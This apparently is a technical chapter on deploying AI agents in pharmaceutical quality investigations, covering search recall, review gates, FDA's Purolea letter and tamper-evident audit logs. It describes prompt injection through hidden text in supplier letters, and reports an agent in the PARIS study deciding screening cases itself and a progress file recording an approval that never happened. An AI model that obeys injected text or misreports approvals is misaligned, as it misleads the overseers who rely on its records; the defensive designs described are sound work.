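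This search method works well for finding an exact clause such as 21 CFR 211.68, the use Pandey and O'Connell emphasise, but poorly for finding an old deviation described in an engineer's own terms. A further model in the prototype re-scores the top candidates, but it can't recover a record that isn't among them. For related deviations, a firm might do better to keep the best results from each list separately.

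### Looking for what the search missed

Logging the agent's queries takes little effort. If the log shows that the agent searched for "door ajar" and "cold store excursion", an engineer might point out that his department used to call the store "Chamber 2". But this only works if someone who knows the missing term reads the log.

The firm can also use known cases to measure the search's recall, which is the share of relevant records it finds. If past investigators identified 200 links between deviations and the search recovers 190 of them, its recall is 95%. At that rate, the search would have only a 74% chance of finding all the relevant records in an investigation that has six (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74), assuming the misses are independent.

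The true recall may well be lower. Investigators probably found those 200 links by searching for similar words, so the test set leaves out the links that are hardest to find. Synthetic records avoid this problem because their writers know every correct answer. But Pandey and O'Connell accept that such tests check the logic of the design and can't reproduce real edge cases. A useful compromise would be to have staff from another department rewrite real deviations in their own terms, then see whether the search still finds them.

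For a first pilot on real records, Pandey and O'Connell propose that people do the same work in parallel with the agent, and that the people's result be the reference wherever the two results differ. Taken literally, this would count the agent as wrong when it found a relevant record that the people had missed. An independent reviewer should examine the disagreements for errors by either the people or the agent.

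A list of what the agent excluded helps if it is short. The search tool could show the titles of the twenty records just below the cut-off, which an experienced investigator could scan in a minute. But the engineer's record might rank 400th, and nobody will read 400 titles. It is often more informative to list the sources the search didn't cover, such as maintenance work orders, paper records or a database from a site the company bought.

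A fixed query, like the one already suggested for lot numbers, is the remedy most likely to find the sixth record. It would retrieve every event linked to the equipment numbers of the cold store, its door, its refrigeration and the ventilation that serves it. This works only if the engineer entered an equipment number and the firm has kept its equipment register accurate. Rombach and colleagues' graph would link records in a similar way, but a language model would have to extract many of the links from free text, and the model could miss the same unusual phrase.

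None of these measures can establish that a search was complete, so the agent should write "the search found five related deviations" and give the search terms and dates it used. The software should reject a draft that omits either. The investigator should also ask the engineers who maintain the room, because one of them may remember the fan.

### Instructions inside incoming documents

A language model receives its configured instructions, the investigator's request and the retrieved documents as one stream of text. It has learned to give some parts more weight than others, but nothing in the model guarantees that it will treat a document only as information. A sentence in a supplier's letter that reads like a command can therefore change what the agent does.

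An attacker could add such a sentence deliberately, perhaps in white text on a white page or in a comment field, where the investigator won't see it but text-extraction software will still pick it up. Such a sentence can also appear by accident. A supplier's form might include the line "Reviewers should record this complaint as closed", meant for the supplier's own staff.

Permissions don't prevent this, as the earlier example of a hidden instruction about stability data showed, and citation checks may not either. Text in the letter might lead the agent to search only for deviations that name the supplier, or to leave out an unfavourable test result. The draft would again be missing a record, this time because somebody intended it, but every citation would be correct.

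Telling the model to ignore instructions in documents is worth doing but is a weak control, as the earlier tests of prompt-only defences against injected commands showed. Changes to the design of the system offer more protection:

- **A separate reader.** One model call, with no tools, reads the letter and returns only set fields, such as the lot number, the claimed limit and the page. The agent that searches and drafts never receives the letter itself.
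- **Searches fixed in advance.** The workflow runs the standard queries for the lot and the equipment before the agent sees any incoming document, so nothing in the letter can narrow them.
- **A second source for claims that matter.** The software rejects a product assessment whose only support for a stability limit is a supplier's letter.
- **No way out.** An agent that can't send email or open web pages can't pass confidential records to whoever wrote the hidden text.
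- **A check for hidden text.** Software compares the extracted text with what is visible on the page and holds the document for a person if they differ.

Each of these measures has a drawback or a gap. The separate reader loses detail, and an instruction can still get through in any field that accepts free text. The reader can also pass on a false number. A supplier could overstate how long the substance survives at 12 °C without hiding any text, and the claim could mislead a human investigator just as well. Of these measures, only the requirement for a second source addresses false claims, and it works only if the firm has stability data that didn't come from the same supplier.

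## Mandatory human review

Even with the right permissions and approved sources, an agent can cite a real stability report for a claim that the report doesn't support. Somebody has to read the report to notice the error. US rules require the quality unit to approve many of the documents that agents now draft. In 2026 the FDA applied those rules to a firm that had let agents write such documents without review.

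### The Purolea letter

FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) is a warning letter, dated 2 April, to a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. FDA investigators spent three days at the plant in October 2025, and the firm told them that it used AI agents to help comply with FDA regulations. It had used the agents to create its product specifications, procedures and master production records, which are the standing instructions for making each batch.

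The investigators also told the firm that it should have carried out process validation before distributing its products. Process validation uses studies to show that a manufacturing process reliably makes product within specification. The firm said its agent had never mentioned this requirement.

The FDA cited the firm under 21 CFR 211.22(c) for failing to review the AI-generated documents. That paragraph requires the quality unit to approve or reject every procedure and specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. The agency also cited 21 CFR 211.100, which covers written production and process controls, for the missing validation. The firm had already stopped production. If it starts again and uses AI for GMP work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". According to DLA Piper's *FDA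 Warning Letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026), this was the first time the agency had cited a drug manufacturer for improper reliance on AI in its GMP duties.

The firm had many problems besides its use of AI. The investigators saw insects, filth and leaves inside the plant, and a loading-dock door that opened directly from the manufacturing area to the outside. The firm released products without testing them for microbes and relied on suppliers' certificates without establishing that the suppliers' tests were reliable. It did not adequately test ingredients at high risk of containing a contaminant that has caused fatal poisonings. Its quality unit did not make sure that anyone reviewed batch records before release, and two of its products, for shingles and genital herpes, were unapproved new drugs. The FDA would very probably have sent a warning letter even if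 people had written every document.

Eglovitch (2026) interviewed the lawyer Kalie Richardson for *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*. Richardson thought the FDA objected to the lack of review, not to AI drafting itself. She also thought nobody at the firm knew enough about GMP to see that the AI was wrong.

If she is right, a signature from somebody at Purolea would have added little. Even a competent reviewer who read the documents one at a time might have missed the validation problem, because none of them would have been a validation plan. Somebody in the quality unit also has to compare the whole set with what the regulations require.

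### The parts of a review gate

A review gate is a point the workflow cannot pass until an authorised person has reviewed and signed. For the product assessment in the cold-store case, it needs five parts:

1. **A draft with no effect.** The agent saves its assessment in a draft field. The workflow engine does not open the decision on the lots until the assessment has a signature.
2. **A named role.** The investigator signs for the conclusion and the quality approver signs to approve it. The system accepts nobody else's signature, and neither of them can sign for the other.
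3. **The evidence.** The screen shows the temperature trace, the current stability report and the lot's full exposure history next to the draft.
4. **The power to reject.** If the quality approver rejects the assessment, the record goes back to the investigator and both lots stay on hold.
5. **A signature bound to one version.** If anybody changes the text after the signature, the record returns to draft and needs signing again.

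Designers in other fields have reached similar arrangements. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that help run computer networks, separates the authority to propose a change from the authority to apply it, so an agent may draft a new configuration but cannot install it. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that assembles a patient's earlier results, drafts an order and queues it for sign-off. *Human review*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, lists appropriate knowledge, experience, authority and independence as qualities to look for in a reviewer.

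21 CFR Part 11 sets most of the rules for the signature. Under section 11.50, a signed electronic record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time of signing, and what the signature means, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. The investigator's signature on an agent's draft should mean "responsibility" rather than "authorship". Section 11.70 requires firms to link each signature to its record so that nobody can cut it out, copy it or transfer it by ordinary means to falsify a record.

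A common way to create that link is a hash, a short code that software calculates from the text and that changes if any character changes. The system stores the hash with the signature and recalculates it whenever somebody opens the record. Section 11.70 does not mention hashes or later edits by an agent. But if the agent could change its text under an existing signature, the quality approver would appear to have approved words he never saw.

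An AI agent can't sign because Part 11 defines an electronic signature as something an individual adopts as the equivalent of a handwritten signature, and each signature must belong to one individual.

A signature shows who signed a record and when, but it is weak evidence that the signer reviewed the record carefully. Under section 11.200, someone who signs several records in one session must enter both a user name and a password for the first, but only one of the two for the rest. A quality approver could therefore sign thirty assessments in a few minutes and still meet every signature requirement.

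### A person somewhere in the loop

Many firms describe their safeguard as a "human in the loop", which can mean much less than a review gate. Draft Annex 22 uses the phrase for the responsibility of qualified staff in non-critical work with language models, and does not specify a gate. Each of these arrangements has a person in the loop and lacks one part of a gate:

| Arrangement | What is missing | Possible result in the cold store |
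|---|---|---|
| The record moves on if nobody objects within 48 hours | A draft with no effect | The severity becomes official while the quality approver is on leave |
| Anyone in the department can click "accept" | A named role | A trainee accepts the product assessment |
| The approver sees only the agent's summary | The evidence | He can't tell that the stability report is out of date |
| The approver can comment but not send the draft back | The power to reject | The investigation continues over his objection |
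| The agent can refresh its text after approval | A signature bound to one version | The approved cause changes from "worn latch" to "door left open" |

People can also believe a review gate exists when it doesn't. *PARIS* (Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which a coordinating agent directs 15 others through a systematic literature review, a structured survey of the research on a question. A researcher was supposed to decide at three checkpoints which borderline studies to include, whether the collection was good enough, and whether to accept the outline. The agents were instructed to stop at these checkpoints, but no software forced them to.

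In the first of two test runs, the researcher told the coordinating agent to settle the borderline cases itself. The agent wrote its own inclusion rule and decided all 72 cases, accepting 25 and excluding 47. It departed from the screening agent's recommendation 15 times. It recorded a reason for each decision, but the system had no way to distinguish its decisions from a person's. In the second run, the progress file listed the outline as approved by the user, but the outline was still marked as awaiting approval and the log contained no decision.

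Cruz and colleagues propose a hard gate that stays shut until a person has written an approval file, but they have not tested it. An agent that can write to the folder holding the approval file could create the file itself. In a quality system, the approval should therefore come from a signing service that the agent's account cannot use.

A hard gate would have stopped the unexplained approval in the second run. It would have helped less in the first, where the researcher chose to hand over the decisions and could just as easily have signed the agent's list without reading it. The runs show that both problems can occur, but two runs audited by the people who built the system don't show how often.

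### How many errors get past a reviewer

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 drafts and 40 of them contain a serious error. A reviewer who catches 70% of the errors finds 28 and lets 12 through. The benefit of a second reviewer, who also catches 70%, depends on which errors the two of them miss:

| Review | Wrong drafts that get through |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| One reviewer | 12 |
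| Two reviewers whose misses are independent | About 4 (12 × 0.3 = 3.6) |
| Two reviewers, when half of the first one's misses are invisible to both | About 8 (6 + 6 × 0.3 = 7.8) |
| Two reviewers who miss the same errors | 12 |

The last three rows would look the same on an organisation chart. In each, the quality approver took no part in the investigation, so the firm has separated investigation from approval. But if the approver and the investigator read the same fluent draft, with the same five related deviations attached, neither is likely to notice a sixth that the search missed.

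The firm can make his review more independent by changing what he sees first. He could open the temperature trace and the lot history, work out the total time above 8 °C, and write down whether the stability data cover it. The system would show him the agent's draft and the investigator's conclusion only after that. This takes longer, so it makes most sense for the product assessment, where an error could reach a patient.

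### Experiments on people who review AI output

The 70% in the example is an assumption, and a firm that has never tested its reviewers doesn't know its own figure. One reason it might be low is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion too readily and overlook evidence against it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial that randomised 44 doctors in Pakistan to two groups. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. One group's recommendations were unaltered, and the other's contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second, a difference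 of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

The study compared doctors who received good advice with doctors who received partly bad advice, and no group worked unaided. Some of the difference may therefore reflect the loss of helpful advice, not harm from the errors. Still, the result is discouraging for firms that plan to rely on training alone, because these doctors had just received much more training than most quality staff will.

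The effort needed to reject a suggestion also affects how well people review it. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in an annotation task. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong engaged less and accepted more incorrect suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably than people who favoured automation. The participants were not professionals with a legal duty to get the answer right, so the effect of requiring corrections may be smaller in a quality unit. But many quality systems create the same incentive by letting an approver accept with one click while requiring a written justification for a rejection.

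Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the agent's permission requests. That figure is hard to interpret because most of the requests may have deserved approval.

As an agent improves, its errors become rarer, and reviewers could miss a larger share of them. In the example above, a reviewer meets one serious error in every 25 drafts. If the agent made a tenth as many serious errors, she would meet one in every 250. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in simulated images of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading an investigation is a different task from scanning an image, and none of these experiments followed reviewers through months of routine work. Even so, reviewers may not maintain the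 catch rate that a firm measures in an agent's first month.

### When the agent gives way to its reviewer

Review can also fail because the agent agrees with the reviewer too easily. Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, tested this in financial auditing. A language model played a senior associate and estimated an uncertain balance, such as an allowance for unpaid debts. It received the company's figures, the audit team's expectation and management's explanation for a lower number.

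A challenger then told the model that its estimate was too high or too low, without offering new evidence. The challenger was the partner in charge, a colleague of equal rank, a reviewer from another audit firm, or the client's finance chief. The experiment covered six cases and 12 model settings, with 9,050 challenges and control messages in all.

The partner's unsupported opinion shifted the average estimate significantly in nine of the 12 settings, and the colleague's in seven. The size of the shift varied greatly between models, as the selection in this table shows. Each entry shows how much further the estimate moved than it did after a neutral request to confirm it, as a percentage of the gap between management's figure and the audit team's expectation.

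| Model | After the partner's challenge | After a colleague's challenge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.4 (not significant) | −2.8 (not significant) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.7 | 2.9 (not significant) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.1 | −0.9 (not significant) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.1 | 9.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 66.9 | 32.4 |

The models resisted the client much better. When the finance chief pushed for management's lower figure, no GPT-6 model lowered its estimate in any trial, and neither did Claude Opus or Sonnet. A hint that the client might offer the associate a job made most models more suspicious, and they often reported it as a threat to their independence. But they also gave way to the reviewer from the other audit firm, so Wang concludes that they distinguish people with a stake in the outcome from people without one. The quality approver has no stake in shipping the batch,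 so an agent is likely to defer to him.

The reviewer might read a draft that calls the excursion "major" and type, "I think this is minor, please reconsider." The agent rewrites the section with reasons for "minor", and the reviewer signs it. A later reader might not notice that both the analysis and the approval express the reviewer's opinion, because the record appears to contain the agent's analysis and a separate approval. When the models in the experiment changed their estimates, they usually justified the new figure with the case materials and mentioned the challenger in only a minority of cases.

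The direction of the shift also depends on the model. The GPT-6 models and Claude Opus moved almost only towards the more cautious estimate, while Sonnet, Haiku and Gemma moved both ways. An approver who only asks whether a draft is too lenient would therefore push the first group towards unnecessary tests and rejected lots.

Wang suggests instructing the agent to treat a challenge without evidence as a request for evidence, but does not claim that this works. A firmer option would be a workflow rule that lets the approver send a draft back to the agent only if he attaches a new document or identifies a specific error, such as a wrong duration. If he disagrees without either, he should write his reasons in the approver's field, since his authority does not depend on the agent's agreement. The agent should still be able to revise its conclusions when given evidence. The models in the study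 also revised their estimates when they received supporting documents, and those revisions were appropriate.

The experiment used one fictional client and had no correct answers to compare estimates against, so it could measure how far estimates moved but not whether they got worse. Each challenge was a single message. No human auditors took the same test, so the study can't show whether agents change their estimates more than people do when challenged.

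### Agents as reviewers

An agent can review drafts faster than a person and does not get tired, so a firm might have one check drafts before the quality approver does. But the reviewing agent may share blind spots with the agent that wrote the draft. Wang adds that two agents reviewing each other may converge because each defers to the other, and the record would show this as agreement.

PARIS included an agent that reviewed the finished manuscripts. In the first run, it used scripts to check that every citation was in the bibliography, that 39 quotations matched their sources and that the study counts agreed. It found 14 minor problems, including a false statement about how many studies in one section had tested language models. In the second run, four files gave the number of included studies as 114, 117, 123 and 125, and the reviewing agent didn't detect the discrepancy.

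Cruz and colleagues consider the checklist of verifiable properties the most useful part of this review. They do not treat the reviewing agent's overall verdict as evidence of quality, partly because it came from the same model family as the agents that wrote the manuscript.

A reviewing agent in the cold-store case could do similar work, such as comparing the duration in the draft with the temperature trace, though ordinary software would do that more reliably. The agent should give the approver a list of specific discrepancies and no recommendation to approve, which would be one more automated suggestion he might accept too readily. The agent's review also can't satisfy the requirement in the Purolea letter, because the FDA specified a human representative of the quality unit.

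### Reviewing every output or a selection

Taken literally, the FDA's phrase "any output or recommendations" would require the quality unit to clear every search result and intermediate summary that an agent produces. DLA Piper reads the letter broadly and advises firms to have a person oversee, review and approve all AI-generated outputs. It says the FDA considers failure to do so a GMP violation.

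A narrower reading of the sentence is also reasonable. A warning letter applies existing law to one firm and does not create a general rule. The agency was writing to a manufacturer whose quality unit had reviewed almost nothing, and its example was the development of procedures and specifications. Section 211.22(c) requires approval of those documents no matter who drafts them, so a firm can't review only a sample. It is less clear whether a firm must review every list of possibly related deviations that an agent produces, since the investigator uses these lists but never submits them for approval.

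The European draft Annex 22 makes full human review depend on how critical the process is and how much the firm has tested the model. Under section 3.3, a firm that has tested a model less because a person makes the decision should define that person's responsibility and monitor their performance. Section 10.5 adds that the firm should keep records of the process. Depending on criticality and testing, this "may imply a consistent review and/or test of every output", according to the text PIC/S published.

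ECA's *What is "Human-in-the-Loop"?*, a trade summary of these sections, leaves out the condition that testing has been reduced, so a reader could conclude that both sections apply to every model that informs a human decision. In the draft, careful review compensates for limited testing, so a firm that has tested a model thoroughly has a better case for reviewing less. Both sections are optional for language models in non-critical work.

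Under industry guidance, human review can decrease over time. Stockton and colleagues describe five stages of autonomy from an ISPE guide. In the first, the AI runs alongside the process and nobody uses its output for decisions. In the second, a person makes an active decision on every output. In the third, the AI carries out a step while a user controls and corrects it. In the fourth, it calls for a person only when an input or output falls outside a set range, and in the fifth it corrects itself. Stockton and colleagues suggest that software that extracts data from side-effect reports might move from the second stage to the third or fourth once the firm has shown that the software is reliable.

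A language model that drafts investigations is poorly suited to the fourth stage, because that stage depends on the system detecting when it needs help. A model can produce a false conclusion with high confidence.

The argument for selective review is that full review spreads attention thinly. The earlier example, again with invented numbers, shows what this depends on:

| Approach to the 1,000 drafts | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
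|---|---|---|
| Review all of them and catch 70% | 28 | 12 |
| Review all of them, but overwork cuts the catch rate to 50% | 20 | 20 |
| Review a random 200 and catch 70% | About 6 | About 34 |
| Review the riskiest 300, which contain 30 of the errors, and catch 90% | 27 | 13 |

In the last row, selective review does almost as well as full review, with less than a third of the reading. But this requires the firm to know which drafts are risky and reviewers to use the extra time well. Obvious signs of risk, such as a high peak temperature, help with some errors, but not with a routine-looking draft that omits an important record.

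Random sampling is a poor way to catch individual errors, but it can show whether the risk ranking works. In the last row, ten errors remain among the 700 unread drafts. A random check of 100 of those drafts would have about a 79% chance of including at least one error, and finding one would be a reason to revise the ranking.

The cold-store company would probably do best to combine full review with sampling. People should review every draft that becomes part of an official record or supports a decision about a lot, which also fits the FDA's wording. The company can review only a sample of the agent's intermediate work, such as search results and summaries of alarm logs, as long as a person reviews the document that work feeds into and fixed queries check for the most serious omissions.

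### Keeping reviewers effective

Inspectors who look for cracks and particles in vials typically qualify on test sets that include known defects. A firm can test its reviewers in a similar way by seeding drafts with deliberate errors. Useful errors for the cold store would include citing a withdrawn stability report, leaving the delivery out of the exposure time, and citing a study that measured only potency.

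To test reviewers, the firm should plant errors in copies of closed cases, because planting them in a live deviation would put false information into a GMP record. It should mix the copies into the normal queue, since reviewers will read them more carefully than usual if they are in a folder called "training". The firm should keep the copies out of any real decision and tell the reviewer that a case was a test as soon as she has signed or rejected it. An approved procedure should describe the test, so that an inspector who finds a planted error understands what it is.

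Tests with seeded errors give only a rough estimate of how many errors a reviewer catches. A reviewer who catches 35 of 50 seeded errors has a measured rate of 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 81%. The firm would need many more cases to rank one reviewer above another. Seeded errors may also be easier to spot than an agent's own mistakes, because a person chose them.

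Seeded errors help with a problem that Stockton and colleagues identify. They recommend monitoring how often reviewers change or add to the AI's output, but a low rate can mean either that the AI is doing well or that reviewers have stopped catching its errors. Looking at both measures together usually separates the two explanations:

| | Reviewers catch most seeded errors | Reviewers miss many seeded errors |
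|---|---|---|
| **They rarely change real drafts** | The agent is probably doing well | Reviewers are probably approving without checking |
| **They often change real drafts** | The agent needs work | Reviewers may be correcting style and missing substance |

The firm should limit the agent's drafting to what the quality approver can review carefully. If a careful review of a product assessment takes 40 minutes and he has four hours a day for reviews, he can complete six, while an agent can write 20. The workflow engine should therefore stop opening new drafting steps when his queue is full. Otherwise unsigned drafts accumulate, and everyone waiting for a batch has a reason to hurry him. A mandatory minimum reading time is a weaker control, since he can leave the window open and do something else, but the firm should still question an approval made after 20 seconds.

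The firm can also change the screen so that approving takes about as much effort as rejecting. Instead of just clicking "approve", the approver might have to enter the total exposure time and select the page of the stability report that covers it. To reject, the approver might only have to pick a short reason from a list and add the details later. The system should not let anyone approve several assessments at once.

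Staff may reasonably see seeded errors and the tracking of approval times as surveillance. The draft annex supports monitoring reviewers "like any other manual process", and this works best when firms respond to poor results first with lighter workloads, better screens or more training. Firms should also score reviewers with ordinary software, because an AI system used to evaluate them could fall into the AI Act's high-risk class for monitoring workers, even though the agent being reviewed does not.

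## Audit records that let an inspector reconstruct a decision

The signature on a product assessment shows that the quality approver accepted it, but not how it was produced. An inspector who arrives six months later has to rely on records the firm made at the time to learn what the agent searched for, which passages it received, and what the investigator changed before the approver read the text.

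### What an ordinary audit trail covers

In the United States, paragraph (e) of eCFR's *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems* requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails that independently log when an operator creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not hide the earlier value. The firm must keep the trail at least as long as the record and let the FDA review and copy it. Paragraph (e) does not require a reason for each change.

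Under section 12 of the European draft of Annex 11, in the text on Part 11 Solutions, the audit trail should capture the user and their role, the old and new values, and the date and time. When somebody changes a value, the system should prompt them for the reason. It should record events as they happen, not at the end of a process, and no user should be able to edit the trail. Only an administrator who does no GMP work may switch the trail off, and doing so should create an entry.

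Suppose the audit trail for cold-store lot B shows that the agent entered an exposure of 3 hours 40 minutes, and that the investigator later changed it to 5 hours 40 minutes, giving the reason "delivery exposure missing". The trail records who made each entry, what changed, when and why. But the inspector still can't tell why the agent missed the delivery, or whether it has missed deliveries in other cases.

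Both rules were also worded without agents in mind. Part 11 covers "operator" entries and the draft annex covers "manual user interactions", so a firm might argue that neither includes an agent's writes. That would be a poor reading of the draft, because its glossary defines an audit trail as a record that allows people to reconstruct how an electronic record was created, changed or deleted. Another clause calls for no loss of data integrity when a computerised system replaces a manual operation, so an agent that takes over an investigator's drafting should leave a trail if the investigator's typing did.

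### Decision provenance

In *Decision Provenance* (2018), Singh, Cobbe and Norval proposed recording an automated decision's inputs, what the system did with them, and the effects that followed. They were writing about connected systems such as smart cities, where a faulty sensor can cause problems several systems away that are hard to trace back. Their records would cover the history of particular data and the wider interactions between systems and organisations. *Towards an accountable Internet of Things* (2021) restates the idea and includes business processes and workflow state in the context to record.

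Drapeau applies decision provenance to GMP. He argues that an audit trail can show that an agent changed a field, while decision provenance would aim to show what information and intermediate actions produced the change. No GMP rule requires decision provenance by that name. The closest equivalent is the traceability that the draft documentation chapter calls for.

The approach suits language models because it doesn't require understanding how they work internally. Singh and colleagues point out that legal transparency usually concerns who was involved and what happened to the data, rather than how an algorithm works. They also accept that provenance won't solve every accountability problem. In the cold store, provenance could show that the agent received the current stability report, but not that the agent interpreted it correctly.

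### What to record, and why

A complete record of one agent run needs these fields:

| Field | What the firm keeps | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The workflow step, the record number and the person the agent is working for | A search that suits a summary may be too narrow for a product assessment |
| Model and configuration version | The supplier's version identifier, the settings and the list of tools | If one draft is faulty, the firm can find others from the same version |
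| Prompt | The full text sent to the model | A remark in the prompt may have influenced the answer |
| Queries | The search terms, filters and version of the search index | They show what the search was capable of finding |
| Passages returned | The text, document version, section and rank | The document store may have changed by the time anybody asks |
| Tool calls | The tool, its arguments, its result and a unique request number | The agent's text may misreport what it did |
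| Refusals | The blocked call and the rule that blocked it | Repeated refusals can reveal a wrong permission or hostile text in a document |
| Errors | Timeouts, empty results and retries | A failed search can look like a search that found nothing |
| Human edits | The old and new text, the editor and the reason | They show who chose the final wording and where the agent tends to go wrong |
| Signature | The signer, the meaning, the time and a hash of the signed version | It ties the approval to the exact text |

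The firm can't list everything the search didn't return, because that would be most of the archive. But it can keep the query and the index version so it can repeat the search later against the same documents.

The software around the model should write all these entries as the events happen. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) notes that compliance guides emphasise this over reconstructing the record when the workflow ends. An agent asked to list its searches at the end of a run could leave one out or invent one.

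A configuration number is useful only if somebody can look up what it meant. Part 11 requires an audit trail of changes to systems documentation. A firm could reasonably keep the same kind of trail for its prompt templates and tool descriptions, so that an inspector can still identify the files in "configuration 3.2" years later.

### A sample log and an inspector's question

This invented log covers the product assessment for lot B. The current stability report allows a total of six hours at up to 12 °C. As in the earlier example, the lot's two hours of warming during delivery are recorded under the substance's old name.

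| No. | Time (UTC) | Actor | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Tue 09:02:11 | Workflow engine | Opens the product assessment on DEV-118 for the investigator; configuration 3.2; saves the prompt |
| 42 | Tue 09:02:15 | Agent | Searches for earlier excursions by the substance's current name; index version 88; no result for lot B |
| 43 | Tue 09:02:18 | Agent | Requests the stability report; the document store times out; the second attempt returns version 4, section 5.1 |
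| 44 | Tue 09:02:24 | Agent | Requests new test results for lot B; the gateway refuses because the laboratory has not approved them |
| 45 | Tue 09:02:41 | Agent | Saves draft 1: exposure 3 h 40 min, "covered" |
| 46 | Tue 10:15:03 | Workflow engine | Runs the fixed query for lot B's number; finds the delivery record, 2 h above 8 °C |
| 47 | Tue 10:31:37 | Investigator | Changes the exposure to 5 h 40 min; reason: "delivery exposure missing"; saves version 2 |
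| 48 | Tue 10:34:10 | Investigator | Signs version 2; meaning: responsibility |
| 49 | Tue 14:10:52 | Quality approver | Opens the delivery record and the stability report |
| 50 | Tue 14:48:20 | Quality approver | Signs version 2; meaning: approval |

Six months later, the inspector notices that the signed exposure is only 20 minutes below the limit. She asks why the first draft omitted the delivery, and whether other lots have the same problem.

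Entry 42 shows that the agent missed the delivery record because it searched by the current name and the record used the old one. Entries 46 and 47 show how the investigator found and corrected the omission, and entry 50 shows that the approver signed the corrected version.

For the second part, the firm can search its logs for every assessment in which the agent looked up a lot's history by name, then run the fixed query on each of those lots. An ordinary audit trail would not support this because it doesn't keep the search terms.

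The log shows that the approver had both documents open for almost 38 minutes, but not whether he read them carefully. Someone with the right expertise still has to decide whether section 5.1 of the stability report covers this excursion.

### Hash chaining in three entries

The log is useful only if nobody can change it undetected. Hash chaining makes changes detectable by using each entry's hash to calculate the next entry's hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorisation system for agents in which each row's hash covers the previous row's hash, a sequence number and the row's contents in a standard format.

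Real systems use a hash function such as SHA-256, which is impractical to work out by hand, but a toy version shows the principle. It multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the number in the new entry, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. The starting hash is zero.

1. The agent's draft gives an exposure of 220 minutes. The first hash is 220.
2. The investigator corrects the exposure to 340 minutes. 31 × 220 + 340 = 7,160, which leaves a remainder of 181.
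3. The quality approver signs version 2, so the number is 2. 31 × 181 + 2 = 5,613, which leaves 628.

Now suppose somebody wants to hide the delivery exposure and changes the second entry from 340 back to 220.

| Entry | Hash in the original log | Hash recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Draft | 220 | 220 |
| 2. Correction | 181 | 61 |
| 3. Approval | 628 | 896 |

A checking program recalculates the chain from the start and finds that entry 2 should now have the hash 61, but the log still contains 181. If the forger replaces 181 with 61, the mismatch moves to entry 3. To avoid a mismatch, he has to recalculate every later hash too, which changes the last one from 628 to 896.

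With the toy function, anyone could find a different entry that gives the same remainder, but nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry that gives the same SHA-256 hash.

An administrator with full control of the log can still rewrite the whole chain, so the firm has to send the latest hash regularly to somewhere the administrator doesn't control, such as an outside timestamping service. If that service holds the hash 628, a rewritten log ending in 896 will not match.

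The outside copy should include the number of entries because, as *BioFirewall* (2026) points out, removing entries from the end of a valid chain leaves a valid chain. If somebody deleted the approval, entries 1 and 2 would still pass the check.

### Missing and false entries

A hash chain can't reveal an event that was never recorded in it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* describes a test from another preprint, in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into logs. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. With so few cases, the outside log's true detection rate could be as low as about 90%, but the difference between the two is hard to explain by chance.

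If the agent's software leaves out a tool call, the hash chain is still valid, because the software calculates the hashes from the events that remain. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident logging system for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals and guarantees only the integrity of events that reach the recorder.

A hash chain also does not show that an entry was true when somebody wrote it. If an investigator records that she examined the door when she never visited the cold store, the chain will preserve her false statement. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise claims only that an outside copy of a hash can support proof that a record existed and has not changed since.

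A firm can check for missing entries by comparing the gateway's log with the audit trail of the system the agent writes to. The gateway gives every call a unique request number, and the quality system stores that number with the resulting change. A program then compares the request numbers in the two records every day.

| Gateway's log | Quality system's audit trail | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
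| Allowed write | Matching change | Normal operation |
| Allowed write | No change | The write failed, or the quality system lost the entry |
| Refused write | Matching change | The refusal did not work |
| No entry | Change from the agent's account | Somebody copied the agent's key, a connection bypasses the gateway, or the gateway lost an entry |

Matching individual numbers is better than comparing daily totals, because a lost entry and an unauthorised write would cancel out in a total. Different administrators should control the two systems, or one person could remove an event from both.

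The comparison works less well for reads, because many quality systems record who changed a document but not who opened it. The firm would need access logs from the document store and the search tool to check the agent's searches. An event that neither side recorded will still go unnoticed.

Proving that something never happened takes more evidence than proving that it did. One authenticated record of the agent releasing a lot would disprove the firm's claim that the agent never releases lots. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* argues in general terms that supporting such a claim requires independent records that would have shown the event if it had happened. In the cold store, the warehouse system's own history of lot status would show any release, so the firm should give the inspector that history as well as the agent's log showing no releases.

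### Two designs: CHAP and Mandato

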